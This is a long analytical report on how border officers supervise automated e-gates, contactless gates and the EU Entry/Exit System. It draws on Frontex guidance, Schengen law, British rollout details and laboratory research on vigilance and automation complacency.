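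The monitoring officer watches the control software, responds to its notifications, decides how to handle exceptions and calls colleagues when necessary. The officer also looks for suspicious behaviour in the queue and at the gates. The listed duties do not include comparing accepted travellers' faces with their passport photographs. An officer might still notice that an impostor seems nervous, which takes no skill at matching faces. But Frontex gives no figure for how often this happens, and watching for nervousness would not help with an impostor who stays calm.

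A second guard, whom Frontex calls "assisting personnel", deals with travellers in person. This assistant handles exceptions, asks short questions and escorts people to the "second line", a fuller check away from the gates. Every monitoring officer must have an assistant available, and the two must have a communication system if they work apart. The monitoring officer must not leave the post while the gates are running, except in an emergency, so the assistant is normally the one who physically stops a traveller.

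The assistant's position matters because only an assistant behind the gates is well placed to stop someone who has just walked through. Frontex notes that assistants behind the gates mainly handle exceptions, while those in front spend more time helping travellers and watching the queue.

The monitoring station should give the officer a view of the travellers, either from a raised position or through cameras. Frontex recommends placing it behind the gates, mainly so that it can serve as an ordinary passport desk if the gates fail. Frontex also accepts a station beside or above the gates, and acknowledges that the space in the hall may determine the position.

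### What the screen shows

Frontex's technical guidelines, a companion document, require the station to display at least the overall result of the face comparison. The live and passport photographs "should" appear as well, with further details on request. A country could therefore meet the mandatory part with a screen that shows only a pass or a fail. An officer who relied on that screen could not spot a false match.

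In 2015, e-gates in France and Hungary used fingerprints as their main biometric check. An officer can't confirm a fingerprint match by looking at the traveller, so officers supervising those gates relied even more on travellers' behaviour and system alerts.

The technical guidelines also recommend a check that would give the officer a reason to look at a particular person. The software compares the photograph printed in the passport with the one on its chip, to detect a forged page. But the printed security features interfere with the comparison, and Frontex warns that it may fail for about 10% of genuine passports. At that rate, seven busy gates that each take 15 seconds per traveller would produce nearly three alerts a minute, almost all of them false. Someone using a borrowed genuine passport would be no more likely than other travellers to trigger an alert, because both photographs show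 the passport's owner.

### How many gates, and for how long

In its guidelines, Frontex says that one officer should monitor no more than seven gates on arrivals or ten on departures, and cites "experience" for these limits. It also refers to field tests with arriving travellers, in which one guard could typically supervise between three and ten gates. It does not say how many guards took part, whether any impostors tried to get through, or what share of them the guards caught. "Supervise" may mean only that the guard kept up with alerts and kept the queue moving.

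Frontex also lists how many gates each officer supervised at the time: three in France and the Netherlands, four to six in Germany, five in Britain, six in Spain, seven in Portugal and five to ten in Finland. The average was about five, which Frontex suggests could be seen as the most effective level. That inference is weak, because agencies may have chosen their numbers to suit their budgets or the size of the hall. Britain later moved to ten gates per officer at larger ports, which is above the Frontex limit for arrivals. Even with seven gates, an officer has only about two seconds for each traveller if each crossing takes 15 seconds.

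Frontex tells agencies to consider local conditions before they decide how many gates each officer should supervise. These conditions include traffic, the quality of the face recognition, the screen design and the officers' training. One country, which Frontex does not name, gave each officer fewer gates at peak hours and more at quiet times. This is sensible because it keeps the time available for each traveller steadier.

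Its advice on reliability is less convincing. It says agencies may adjust the number of gates each officer supervises once the system has proved reliable and officers know it well. They can also simplify the display so that each officer can take on more gates. This makes sense for faults and alarms, since a better system produces fewer of them. But greater reliability also encourages automation complacency, which makes officers more likely to miss false matches. Adding gates also cuts the time they have to check each traveller.

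The 30-minute limit on monitoring applies when travellers arrive continuously. An officer may work longer if there are pauses between flights or if traffic is moderate. Frontex suggests that the monitoring officer and the assistant swap jobs every 20 to 30 minutes, which gives each a break from the screen without extra staff. The limit fits psychologists' findings on the vigilance decrement, but Frontex cites no experiment for it. British officers often worked well over twice that long despite similar advice, so the written limit is poor evidence of how long Schengen officers spend at the screen.

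### The exceptions officers prepare for

Every site must have a handbook for unusual situations, and staff must practise the responses. If two people enter a gate together, officers must stop both. An adult carrying a child goes to a staffed desk. A watchlist match or an unreadable chip leads to a second-line check.

When the face comparison fails, the monitoring officer decides what to do next. Some systems let the officer admit the traveller from the monitoring station, without a manual check. This is faster than a referral, but if the software was right to refuse the traveller, the officer admits an impostor whom the gate had caught. The officer must decide by comparing two unfamiliar faces, possibly on a screen and with a queue building up.

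Frontex gives recommendations for thirteen kinds of exception, but none covers a traveller whom the gate has accepted but the officer doubts. The closest is trespassing, for which agencies must have a practised way to catch the person quickly, such as a patrol or remotely controlled doors. The same response would work against an impostor if the officer suspected one.

### Testing the software and testing the officer

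Frontex caps the false match rate at 0.1% and recommends a false non-match rate of no more than 5%. It also describes a simple way to measure the false match rate at a working gate. The system temporarily keeps the passport photographs of the last ten travellers and compares each new traveller's live face with them. The photographs show other people, so any match is false.

Frontex recommends at least 30,000 such comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they would produce about 30 false matches. If the comparisons were independent, that result would put the true rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.14%. Because the method pairs travellers roughly at random, it understates the risk from lookalikes, but it gives the agency a number it can track from year to year.

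The guidelines contain no comparable routine for the officer. In 2015, Frontex described officers' performance at face verification as "unknown" and said that this prevented a fuller comparison between e-gates and manual checks. One of Frontex's own principles is that a traveller should get the same outcome from an automated check as from a manual one, but nobody can confirm that without knowing how often officers at desks make mistakes. Frontex called for an academic study of the gates in operation to help provide the missing evidence.

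Frontex also advises agencies to have independent specialists attack the gates during a pilot and regularly afterwards, including through physical security tests. These tests could have supplied the missing measurement. Testers could set a gate to accept volunteers carrying other people's passports. Even with only 50 volunteers, if officers stopped none, the agency could be 95% confident that officers would catch fewer than about 6% of similar impostors.

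### What the Schengen Borders Code requires

Regulation 2017/2225 added rules on automated checks to the Schengen Borders Code in preparation for the Entry/Exit System, a database of short visits by people from outside the EU. The consolidated Code on EUR-Lex covers e-gates and "self-service systems", which are usually kiosks. A border guard must supervise both and is "in charge of detecting any inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use". Someone who enters on another person's passport is using the gate fraudulently, so the guard's duty includes detecting people the gate wrongly accepts.

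According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, guards need the results of automated checks so that they can take the appropriate decisions. They also have to supervise travellers to prevent fraud, and should pay particular attention to minors.

For every crossing, the Code requires the kiosk or gate to make its results available to a guard, who monitors them and either authorises the crossing or refers the traveller for further checks, whereas in Britain eligible visitors obtain leave to enter by passing through the gate. However, the Code's articles on automated checks set no minimum time for the decision, do not limit the number of gates per guard and do not require the photographs to be displayed. A guard who lets through a long series of positive results without examining them could appear to be authorising each crossing, just like a guard who examines every result.

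The guard must refer a traveller in any of these situations:

- the system cannot verify the passport's chip or use its photograph, or the traveller is not yet enrolled in the Entry/Exit System;
- the traveller does not meet a condition for entry or exit;
- the results cast doubt on the traveller's identity or indicate a threat to security or public health;
- there is doubt;
- no e-gate is available.

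The supervising guard may also refer someone for other reasons. This gives the guard clear authority to contradict a positive result, which matters most when a gate has accepted an impostor. But the Code can't make a guard suspicious enough to use that authority.

The rule requires a "sufficient number of staff" only for helping people use the equipment. An airport could meet that requirement with staff who show travellers where to put their passports and still have too few guards watching the results.

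These detailed rules cover travellers registered in the Entry/Exit System. Under the Code, countries may also let EU citizens use e-gates. For EU citizens, supervision depends more on the Code's general rules about border guards, on national practice and on the Frontex guidelines.

Countries may run programmes for frequent travellers whom officials have vetted in advance. At the border, a guard may compare such a traveller's face by eye with the photographs on the chip and in the Entry/Exit System, without any electronic comparison. Guards must still carry out full verification on some of these travellers, partly at random. If guards judged the match by eye first and recorded both results, the random checks could show how often they wrongly accept someone.

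### First and later visits under the Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System, or EES, began operating on 12 October 2025. It records the entries and exits of non-EU nationals who make short visits to 29 European countries. The division of work between machine and guard depends on what the system already holds about the traveller:

| Situation | What the equipment may do | What a guard must do |
|---|---|---|
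| The EES holds no record | Check the passport and face, then collect the data for a new file | Compare the traveller and passport with those at the kiosk, and decide on entry |
| The existing record needs updating | Collect the new data | Check that the update is correct, and decide on entry |
| The traveller is enrolled and the chip and its photograph work | Carry out the border checks | Monitor the results, then authorise the crossing or refer the traveller |
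| The chip or its photograph does not work | Carry out part of the checks | Do the rest, and confirm that the traveller used the same passport at the kiosk |
| The kiosk and e-gate stand apart | Check again at the gate, with at least one biometric | Supervise both |

New visitors therefore always meet a guard, who scrutinises them more closely than a monitoring officer can. Under the Code, the guard confirms that the passport is the one the kiosk read and that the traveller's face matches the image the kiosk took. For people who don't need a visa, the guard also confirms the fingerprints. These comparisons would catch two people who swapped places between the kiosk and the desk. They would not catch an impostor whom the kiosk had wrongly matched to the passport, because the same person would still be holding the same document.

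The guard can look at the passport photograph and ask questions. But if the guard misses the impostor, the new file will link the impostor's face to the passport holder's name, and a later comparison with that file could appear to confirm the false identity.

The EES protects honest travellers who have already registered better than a passport check alone. Someone who borrows their passport has to resemble both the photograph on the chip and the person in the EES file. Kiosks can also search the database for an existing record of the same person. A mismatch gives the guard a reason to stop someone, without relying on the guard to notice a face among hundreds.

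By August 2026, the Entry/Exit System had recorded more than 160 million entries and exits and more than 50,000 refusals of entry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026). That is about one refusal for every 3,200 recorded crossings. The European Commission considered more than 1,500 of the people refused to be a serious security risk. People can be refused for many reasons besides a false identity, and the total, like Britain's refusal figures, excludes any impostors who got through. It also does not measure how often a supervising guard caught someone the equipment had accepted.

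### Queues and suspended checks

Registration takes time. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, reported that processing time had risen from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger. If all that time were spent at a desk, a guard who used to process 180 people an hour would process 40. Kiosks can take some of the work, but they need supervision too, and each new visitor still has to see a guard. An agency short of staff may be tempted to move guards from monitoring screens to desks, much as managers at Luton diverted relief officers during busy periods.

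Border queues at airports reached five hours in July 2026, during the system's first summer, according to *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* (Lilley, 2026). A photograph caption in *European airlines warn of new border rules breakdown during peak travel period* (Rose, 2026) described shortages of border guards, infrastructure and automated equipment.

A temporary rule let authorities stop collecting biometrics for up to six hours. In August, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that authorities were having to switch the system off when too many people were using it, which stopped them from collecting biometrics.

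When the collection of biometrics is suspended, guards cannot compare a traveller's new face image or fingerprints with an earlier EES record, so they depend more on the passport and their own judgement. This happens when queues are longest and guards have the least time for each traveller, so an impostor could take advantage by arriving on a busy holiday weekend. A first-time visitor who enters during a suspension may also have no face image or fingerprints on file for comparison on the next trip.

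The rule expired on 6 September 2026, although nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension (Corry, 2026, *No more opt-outs for airport queues*). Early figures put the average wait at 13 minutes, with queues of two and a half hours at Prague (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). Dover had still not begun biometric checks on 7 September (Rowland, 2026, *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*).

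Guards can still relax checks under the Code, but only temporarily, and only when unforeseeable events have caused excessive waits and the border post has used all its staff, facilities and organisational resources. The guard in command makes the decision. An ordinary holiday peak would not easily qualify, because airports can predict it. Even when guards relax the checks, they must enter travellers' data in the EES. They may record crossings by hand, without biometrics, only if the central system and every electronic backup fail.

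In October, Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for home affairs, blamed member states for the problems and said they had had enough time to prepare (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB, havalimanlarında uygulanan Giriş/Çıkış Sistemi'ndeki aksaklıklardan üye ülkeleri sorumlu tuttu*). In December, the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). Countries can respond with more guards, more equipment or both. The Code does not limit how many gates one guard can supervise, so a country could shorten its queues by installing more gates without assigning more guards to watch them.

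## Contactless and walk-through gates: supervision when travellers no longer stop

Border agencies can also shorten queues by making each crossing quicker. In autumn 2026 Britain began introducing contactless gates, which compare a traveller's face with a photograph the government already holds, so the passport can stay in a bag. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wants to photograph some travellers as they walk.

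Contactless gates remove the need to present a passport, which mainly affects what an officer can find out about a traveller. They can still have doors that hold the traveller until the software has finished. A walk-through system photographs people on the move and may have no doors, which affects whether an officer can stop someone.

### Finding the right photograph

In an ordinary e-gate, the software compares the traveller's face with the photograph on the passport's chip. Without the passport, it needs another way to choose a photograph. If the traveller scans a boarding pass or a phone, the gate can look up one record and is still performing verification. If the traveller presents nothing, the software has to search a set of stored photographs, called a gallery, for a matching face. This search is identification, even if the gallery contains only the passengers on one flight.

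The government's wording leaves open whether the British gates search many records or check each traveller against one. In *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use egates*, the government wrote that the technology would "verify someone's identity", which in everyday English could mean either. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* says the gates match faces with government databases, which suggests a search but could also describe a gate that looks up a single record.

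The difference matters because the risk of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the gallery holds *N* people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that someone who is not in the gallery matches at least one person in it is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| Gallery | *f* = 1 in 1,000,000 | *f* = 1 in 100,000 | *f* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
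| 300 people (one flight) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,000 people (several hours of arrivals) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99% |
| 46 million people | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The last row uses the number of British passport holders in the government's database, which Wilding and Hymas report in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger would match about 46 of them. A gate that searches therefore needs a short list of expected travellers. It also needs a much stricter threshold than an ordinary e-gate, because at Frontex's cap of one in 1,000, a quarter of strangers would match someone on a single flight.

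The stranger might be a passenger who needs a visa and joins the wrong queue. A deliberate impostor would more likely fly under the name on a borrowed passport. The owner's photograph would then be in the gallery, and the impostor could get in by resembling the owner or, with less chance of success, anyone else on the list.

Searching a gallery is harder when brothers and sisters take the same flight, as they often do, because they can look alike. But a gallery also lets the software refer certain travellers to an officer. It could refer anyone whose two best matches have similar scores, or anyone who matches a record that somebody else has already used that day. Neither rule would catch an impostor who travels alone.

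### The British rollout

In 2021 the Home Office planned "contactless corridors", in which travellers would walk past cameras without using an e-gate. This was its third such scheme in a decade, according to New Statesman (2021). The system it has now introduced is less ambitious. It keeps the gates, but travellers no longer present a passport.

Border Force tried this at Manchester Airport for three weeks in October 2025, using existing e-gates. The system sent travellers to an officer if it did not recognise them or they needed more questioning. Phil Douglas, head of Border Force, said the technology had "considerably reduced" processing times, according to Biometric Update.

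The Home Office has said much less about accuracy. In December 2025, the minister Mike Tapp answered a parliamentary question about how it had evaluated facial recognition at the border. He said that border technology was "rigorously tested" but gave no results (Parallel Parliament's *Immigration Controls* (2025)). A month later, he was asked for the results of the October pilot. He again gave none and promised more details later in the year (Parallel Parliament's *Eurostar* (2026)).

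The UK rollout of contactless e-gates had begun by 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *UK airport e-gates to become passport-free and contactless by early 2027* (2026). *UK airports are swapping passports for contactless ‘face scanners’* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Birmingham and East Midlands would come first, followed by eleven more airports, including Heathrow and Gatwick, in early 2027. Later in October 2026, the technology company Amadeus confirmed that its gates were working at East Midlands (Burt, 2026, *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*).

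Lawrence wrote that only British passport holders could use the new gates at first. But the Home Office's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*, updated on 3 November, says travellers of every nationality eligible for e-gates can use contactless travel at participating airports. Either the Home Office widened access within weeks or the guide describes the scheme as it will eventually work.

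More gates are coming. The Home Office (2025) awarded the manufacturer Thales a five-year contract worth up to £54.2 million. In its tender, *Future eGates*, the Home Office asked for gates capable of "fully automating the processing of passengers". Douglas has said he intends "almost everybody" to use an e-gate of some kind. Border Force had 293 e-gates in June 2026 but does not disclose how many each port has (Parallel Parliament's *Airports* (2026)), so outsiders cannot easily work out how many gates each officer watches.

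### What a 25% saving would do to monitoring

Douglas's main claim for the new gates is a 25% saving. Lawrence reported this as a possible cut in waiting times, whereas LADbible's *'Contactless borders' to allow Brits to move through airports without scanning passports* (2026) described it as a faster process. Waiting time includes the queue, so cutting it by 25% does not mean each traveller spends 25% less time at the gate.

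If time at the gate does fall by a quarter, from an assumed 15 seconds to 11.25, an officer watching ten busy gates has about 1.1 seconds for each traveller instead of 1.5. To restore the lost time, Border Force would have to reduce each officer's load to seven or eight gates. An airport could instead run fewer gates because each one is faster, which would leave the officer's time per traveller unchanged. The effect on supervision therefore depends on how managers use the extra capacity.

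Privacy groups object to the surveillance and cost of facial recognition at airports, as well as its errors. When Border Force set out its plans in January 2024, Big Brother Watch warned of serious privacy threats, technical failures and costs to the taxpayer (*Facial recognition at airports might sound convenient for travellers*, 2024). In October 2026, campaigners called the technology error-prone and said it risked creating a surveillance state without proper laws (BriefTea, *UK airports to trial facial recognition instead of passport scans*).

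The best algorithms' results in NIST's tests make the "error-prone" charge hard to accept, but the Home Office could answer it properly only by publishing its own gates' error rates. The worry about surveillance has some support, since Wilding and Hymas found that police had secretly run hundreds of facial recognition searches on the passport database. Even an officer who caught every impostor at the gate would not prevent such searches.

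### When the stored photograph is wrong

Checking travellers against a government record instead of a passport chip can prevent some fraud and mistakes. Guild and Barclay explain in *About Face* that, for British citizens, the gate can use the photograph the Home Office stored when it issued the passport. A forger gains nothing by altering a chip that the gate never reads. Travellers also can't accidentally swap passports at the gate, as two cousins did at Stansted. A morphed photograph is still a problem, because if the passport office accepted it, the same image will be in the government's records.

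Most foreign visitors who don't need a visa must apply online for an Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA), and their photographs come from that application. The government had issued 24.8 million ETAs when *More children eligible for eGates in boost for families this summer* was published. Applicants upload an image of the passport's photo page and a photograph of themselves, and software compares the two. Guild and Barclay expect the stored ETA photograph to replace the one on the passport chip.

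This could move the critical check from the airport to the online application. Suppose an impostor applies with someone else's passport and a photograph of their own face, and the software wrongly matches the two faces. If the gate later uses the applicant's photograph, it will compare two images of the impostor and correctly find a strong match. A monitoring officer who looked carefully at both images would also see the same person. The Home Office could reduce this risk by having the gate also compare the live face with the photograph on the passport page in the file, and by showing the officer all three images.

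Accidental errors in the records have a similar effect. Guild and Barclay cite a 2024 Guardian report that flaws in a Home Office database had left 76,000 people listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. They also describe a woman whose eVisa, the digital record of her right to live in Britain, showed her husband's picture. A gate that relied on this record would refuse her. It might also accept her husband in her name, and the officer's screen would then show a convincing match.

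Guild and Barclay wrote in May 2025, before the Manchester trial, and the Home Office may have corrected many records since. They argue that the Home Office should fix these problems before it pilots the technology, and that the passport should remain central to the decision on entry. Part of their case is that other states may resent Britain relying on its own records instead of the passport, which is the issuing state's confirmation that someone is its citizen.

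### A second attempt before an officer looks

Travellers must still carry their passports. According to LADbible, someone whose face the system fails to recognise can scan their passport, and then see an officer if necessary. Travellers the gate accepts get through without showing a passport, so the passport check applies only to those it refuses.

The new gates should also send fewer people to the referrals desk for trivial reasons. *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* lists damaged chips, passports without a chip and incorrectly inserted pages as causes of referral. None of these can stop a traveller whom the gate identifies by face alone. Referrals officers would have more time for the remaining cases, and a larger share of those would involve a real question about identity.

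But a second attempt also gives an impostor another chance. In a hypothetical case, a genuine traveller has a 5% chance of failing each comparison and a lookalike has a 5% chance of passing each. If the two results were independent, only 0.25% of genuine travellers would fail both, while 9.75% of lookalikes would pass at least one. In practice the results would be correlated, because both comparisons use the same face and perhaps the same photograph, so each true figure would lie between the one given here and 5%.

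The failed first attempt could help the monitoring officer. If the screen marked everyone who got in only after scanning a passport, the officer could concentrate on about one traveller in 20. Most of these travellers would be genuine, but the officer would have a reason to look at them.

### Stopping someone who is walking

CBP's plans would remove the pause as well. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the agency wanted to capture faces in motion for Global Entry, its programme for pre-vetted travellers. The existing portals require people to stop and line up with the camera. Unless travellers identify themselves another way as they approach, a walk-through system has to identify them from their faces, perhaps by searching a gallery limited to members who are due to arrive. The vetting applies to the member,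 so it offers little reassurance about an impostor whom the software mistakes for one.

Britain has tested a similar idea for cars. The Independent reports that four companies took part in Home Office trials between December 2024 and February 2025, and that one of them, iProov, said the technology would identify people inside their vehicles. Under these plans, only "passengers of interest", picked out when they applied for an ETA, would still face manual checks (The Connexion's *Facial recognition set to replace passports for Britons travelling from France*). An officer would then choose whom to check using information about the name on the application, before anyone had seen the traveller's face.

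Without doors, a refusal no longer holds the traveller in place until an officer arrives:

| | Passport e-gate | Contactless e-gate | Walk-through corridor without doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph used | Passport chip | Government record | Government record |
| If the software finds no match | The door stays shut | The door stays shut | The traveller walks on until someone stops them |
| If the software accepts an impostor | The door opens as usual | The door opens as usual | The traveller walks on as usual |
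| How an officer can stop someone | Lock, controls or a colleague | Lock, controls or a colleague | A colleague, or a door further ahead |

Suppose the software takes two seconds to raise an alert, the officer takes three to pick out the right person, and a colleague takes five to reach them. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the traveller has covered 14 metres. If one person passes the camera every second, ten others have followed, and the officer must not mistake any of them for the person in the alert. At a false non-match rate of 5%, there would be three such alerts a minute, almost all for genuine travellers. A longer corridor with a door at the end would solve much of the problem, but some people would have to stop again.

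A contactless gate system has to raise an alert when it does not recognise someone, whereas a watchlist search raises one when it does. Britain's immigration police, Immigration Enforcement, plan to use live facial recognition to find people trying to enter in breach of a deportation order. According to their *Equality Impact Assessment*, a match prompts an officer to look at the images and make the final decision. A contactless gate lets a matched traveller through without that decision, so having officers review watchlist matches is no check on the matches that open gates.

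Foreign systems have served as models for the British one. Biometric Update names Dubai and Australia, and Southan (2024), in *Facial recognition to replace passport checks at UK airports*, cites the face-scanning clearance that Singapore's Changi Airport was introducing that year. Results from busy airports can show whether passport-free clearance handles large crowds, but that is not evidence that officers catch impostors.

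### Where the saved time goes

Ministers say automation lets officers concentrate on people who may be dangerous. Hansard's *Draft Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) records that Tapp made this argument in June 2026 when he asked MPs to lower the minimum age for e-gates, and that the opposition agreed. The argument is reasonable as far as staffing goes, because an officer who no longer stamps or scans hundreds of ordinary passports can spend longer questioning someone whom a watchlist or a colleague has flagged.

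The argument is weaker for impostors. Advance checks can only flag names that look risky, and an impostor will prefer to travel under one that doesn't. At a staffed desk, handing over the passport gives an officer a routine reason to look at each face and ask a question. Ordinary e-gates had already removed that conversation. Contactless gates also remove the need to present the passport, and walk-through systems remove the moment when the traveller stands still. Each step gives the monitoring officer fewer chances to become suspicious of someone the software has accepted.

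Officers may not spend the saved time on higher-risk travellers, because Tuckett found pressure to prioritise queues over further examination. Border Force could support the ministers' claim by publishing how many officer hours it has moved from desks to targeted checks and what those checks found. When an MP asked in June whether the Home Office would monitor accuracy after lowering the age limit, Tapp said he regularly reviewed "friction rates, data and stats" with officials. If friction means travellers being held up, that rate would fall whenever the gates accepted more people, including impostors.

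Tapp also told MPs that officers would remain a "visible presence" at e-gates, monitoring their use and stepping in where necessary. That commits Border Force to keeping staff in the hall, but not necessarily the officer who monitors the gates. Contactless gates make it easier to move that officer to another room, since both photographs are already on a screen and there is no passport to inspect. An officer there could still lock a gate that has doors, but in an open corridor could only call a colleague.

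## Laboratory tests of people monitoring reliable automation

Border agencies rely on monitoring officers to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1940s, first with a simple test inspired by radar watching and later with simulated cockpits. They did not test gate officers, so their results apply to border gates only to the extent that each task resembles the officer's job.

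### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch their screens before they began missing signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the "Clock Test" to find out, as Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a dial in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. Detection fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

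This vigilance decrement also affects people whose job is to keep watch. The University of Chichester describes studies in which lifeguards' detection worsened after 10 to 30 minutes, regardless of experience, although experienced lifeguards still did better than novices.

These findings support the 30-minute limit in the British and Frontex guidance, but long stints may matter less than having too little time per traveller. If a fresh officer could stop 60% of the impostors whose faces they examined, a fall of about 10% would leave that figure at 50% or slightly more. An officer who has one second per traveller misses far more impostors because they never examine most of the faces.

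Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Some think monotony lets attention drift, in which case officers may benefit from more varied work. Others think continuous watching uses up mental resources, which would mean officers need rest. Detections can also fall because people require stronger evidence before reporting a target, even when they can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

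### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used the vigilance findings in a broader argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators with whatever tasks they could not automate and the job of checking that the automation works.

Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

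Bainbridge's more serious objection is that when a computer makes decisions better than a person can, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." The operator cannot check such decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

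This applies directly to face comparison. If an algorithm is better than the officer at comparing strangers' faces, the officer will be wrong in most of their disagreements. It applies much less to tailgating or a jammed door, where the officer can see what has happened. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a false match is not an obvious failure.

She also warned that operators' skills fade when they stop using them, and that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators. Someone who had only ever watched gates would have much less experience to draw on than an officer who had spent years at a passport desk.

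Bainbridge reported no experiment. Her word "impossible" also overstates the vigilance evidence, because Mackworth's participants became worse at detecting signals but still detected some. Researchers needed to test separately whether people neglect a machine because it has been reliable.

### The 1993 complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran that test in two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The earlier *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

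Each participant did three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

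In every ten-minute block, the gauges malfunctioned 16 times, with a pointer drifting from its normal position. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant also missed it, the fault disappeared after ten seconds.

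The researchers varied how many faults the software missed, and whether that number stayed the same:

| Condition | Faults left to the participant in each ten-minute block | Share of those faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high reliability | 2 of 16 | Low until the software failed completely |
| Constant low reliability | 7 of 16 | Low until the software failed completely |
| Variable reliability | Alternately 2 and 7 of 16 | Above 80% after the first 40 minutes |

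The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block, and the gap grew. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the software off, so it no longer corrected any faults. People in the constant groups then detected more faults than before, but still fewer than those in the variable group. Both groups had done well before the experiment, when everyone monitored the gauges by hand.

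Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result. They thought people would form an early view of a machine that always behaved the same way and stop questioning that view, but would keep reassessing a machine whose reliability changed.

The researchers were surprised that the two constant groups did not differ significantly from each other, even though one had to catch more than three times as many faults. This is weak evidence that the level of reliability does not matter, because the experiment could have detected only a large difference if they divided participants evenly, with six people in each group.

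In the other 1993 experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was then "very efficient", and that constant or variable reliability made no difference. An air traffic control simulation from the 1980s also found no evidence that people with a computer aid detected problems less well than people without one. In these experiments, people neglected a reliable machine when other work competed for their attention, so reliability does not automatically lead to neglect.

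### Which condition resembles the gates

A monitoring officer who also answers colleagues' questions, logs faults and restarts equipment is much like the participants who had three tasks and automation of constant reliability. The gates behave the same way day after day, and the other jobs require an immediate response, while a false match does not. An officer who only watches the screen is closer to the participants in the single-task experiment, which suggests that having someone else log faults could improve detection.

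How much it would improve is unclear. The automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes, so the single-task group had constant practice at finding them, whereas an officer may never meet an impostor. A displaced pointer is also much easier to recognise than an impostor who resembles the passport photograph. A trained officer has more reason to care about the outcome than a volunteer watching simulated gauges, but motivation doesn't replace practice, and people's ability to match faces is limited.

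Bailey and Scerbo (2007) made failures much rarer, which is closer to conditions at a border than a display that fails twice in ten minutes. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the researchers measured whether they detected a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, which became worse as people gained experience with the system. Experience at the gates is therefore unlikely, by itself, to teach officers to find false matches.

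More recent research on driving has had mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, noted that some earlier studies had found drivers looking away from the road much more with partial automation on, while others had not. Findings on mental workload also conflicted. Drivers may therefore use the attention that automation frees in different ways. Research published in 2026 has turned to silent failures, which give the supervisor no warning. It is still unclear how far a system's reliability has to fall before people report a problem, so border gates could become measurably less accurate without an officer noticing.

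### Why attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey explained these results in terms of attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them. The joystick target drifts if the participant ignores it, but the automated gauges seem to need no attention. The participant therefore shifts attention to the manual tasks and no longer has the information needed to detect a failure.

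Experience can strengthen the shift, because each time someone checks less and nothing bad happens, checking less seems safer. But noticing even one failure can considerably reduce a person's trust and make them check more often. People have to find out about the failure for this to happen, so an officer who misses a false match can become more confident in the gates.

The same account links complacency with automation bias, which can mislead even an officer who does look at both photographs. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Adding a second officer therefore does not guarantee an independent check, since both officers can rely on the same green light.

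An earlier experiment in the 1992 report shows that people can supervise automation poorly even when they know they may be questioned about it. Software took over one of three flight tasks for ten-minute blocks and occasionally made errors planted by the researchers. Participants later reported noticing 50% of the errors in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures depend partly on memory, because the researchers did not ask after every block. Fuel management had the lowest figure, possibly because it was more complicated and so harder to supervise at a glance.

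### More automation and harder recovery

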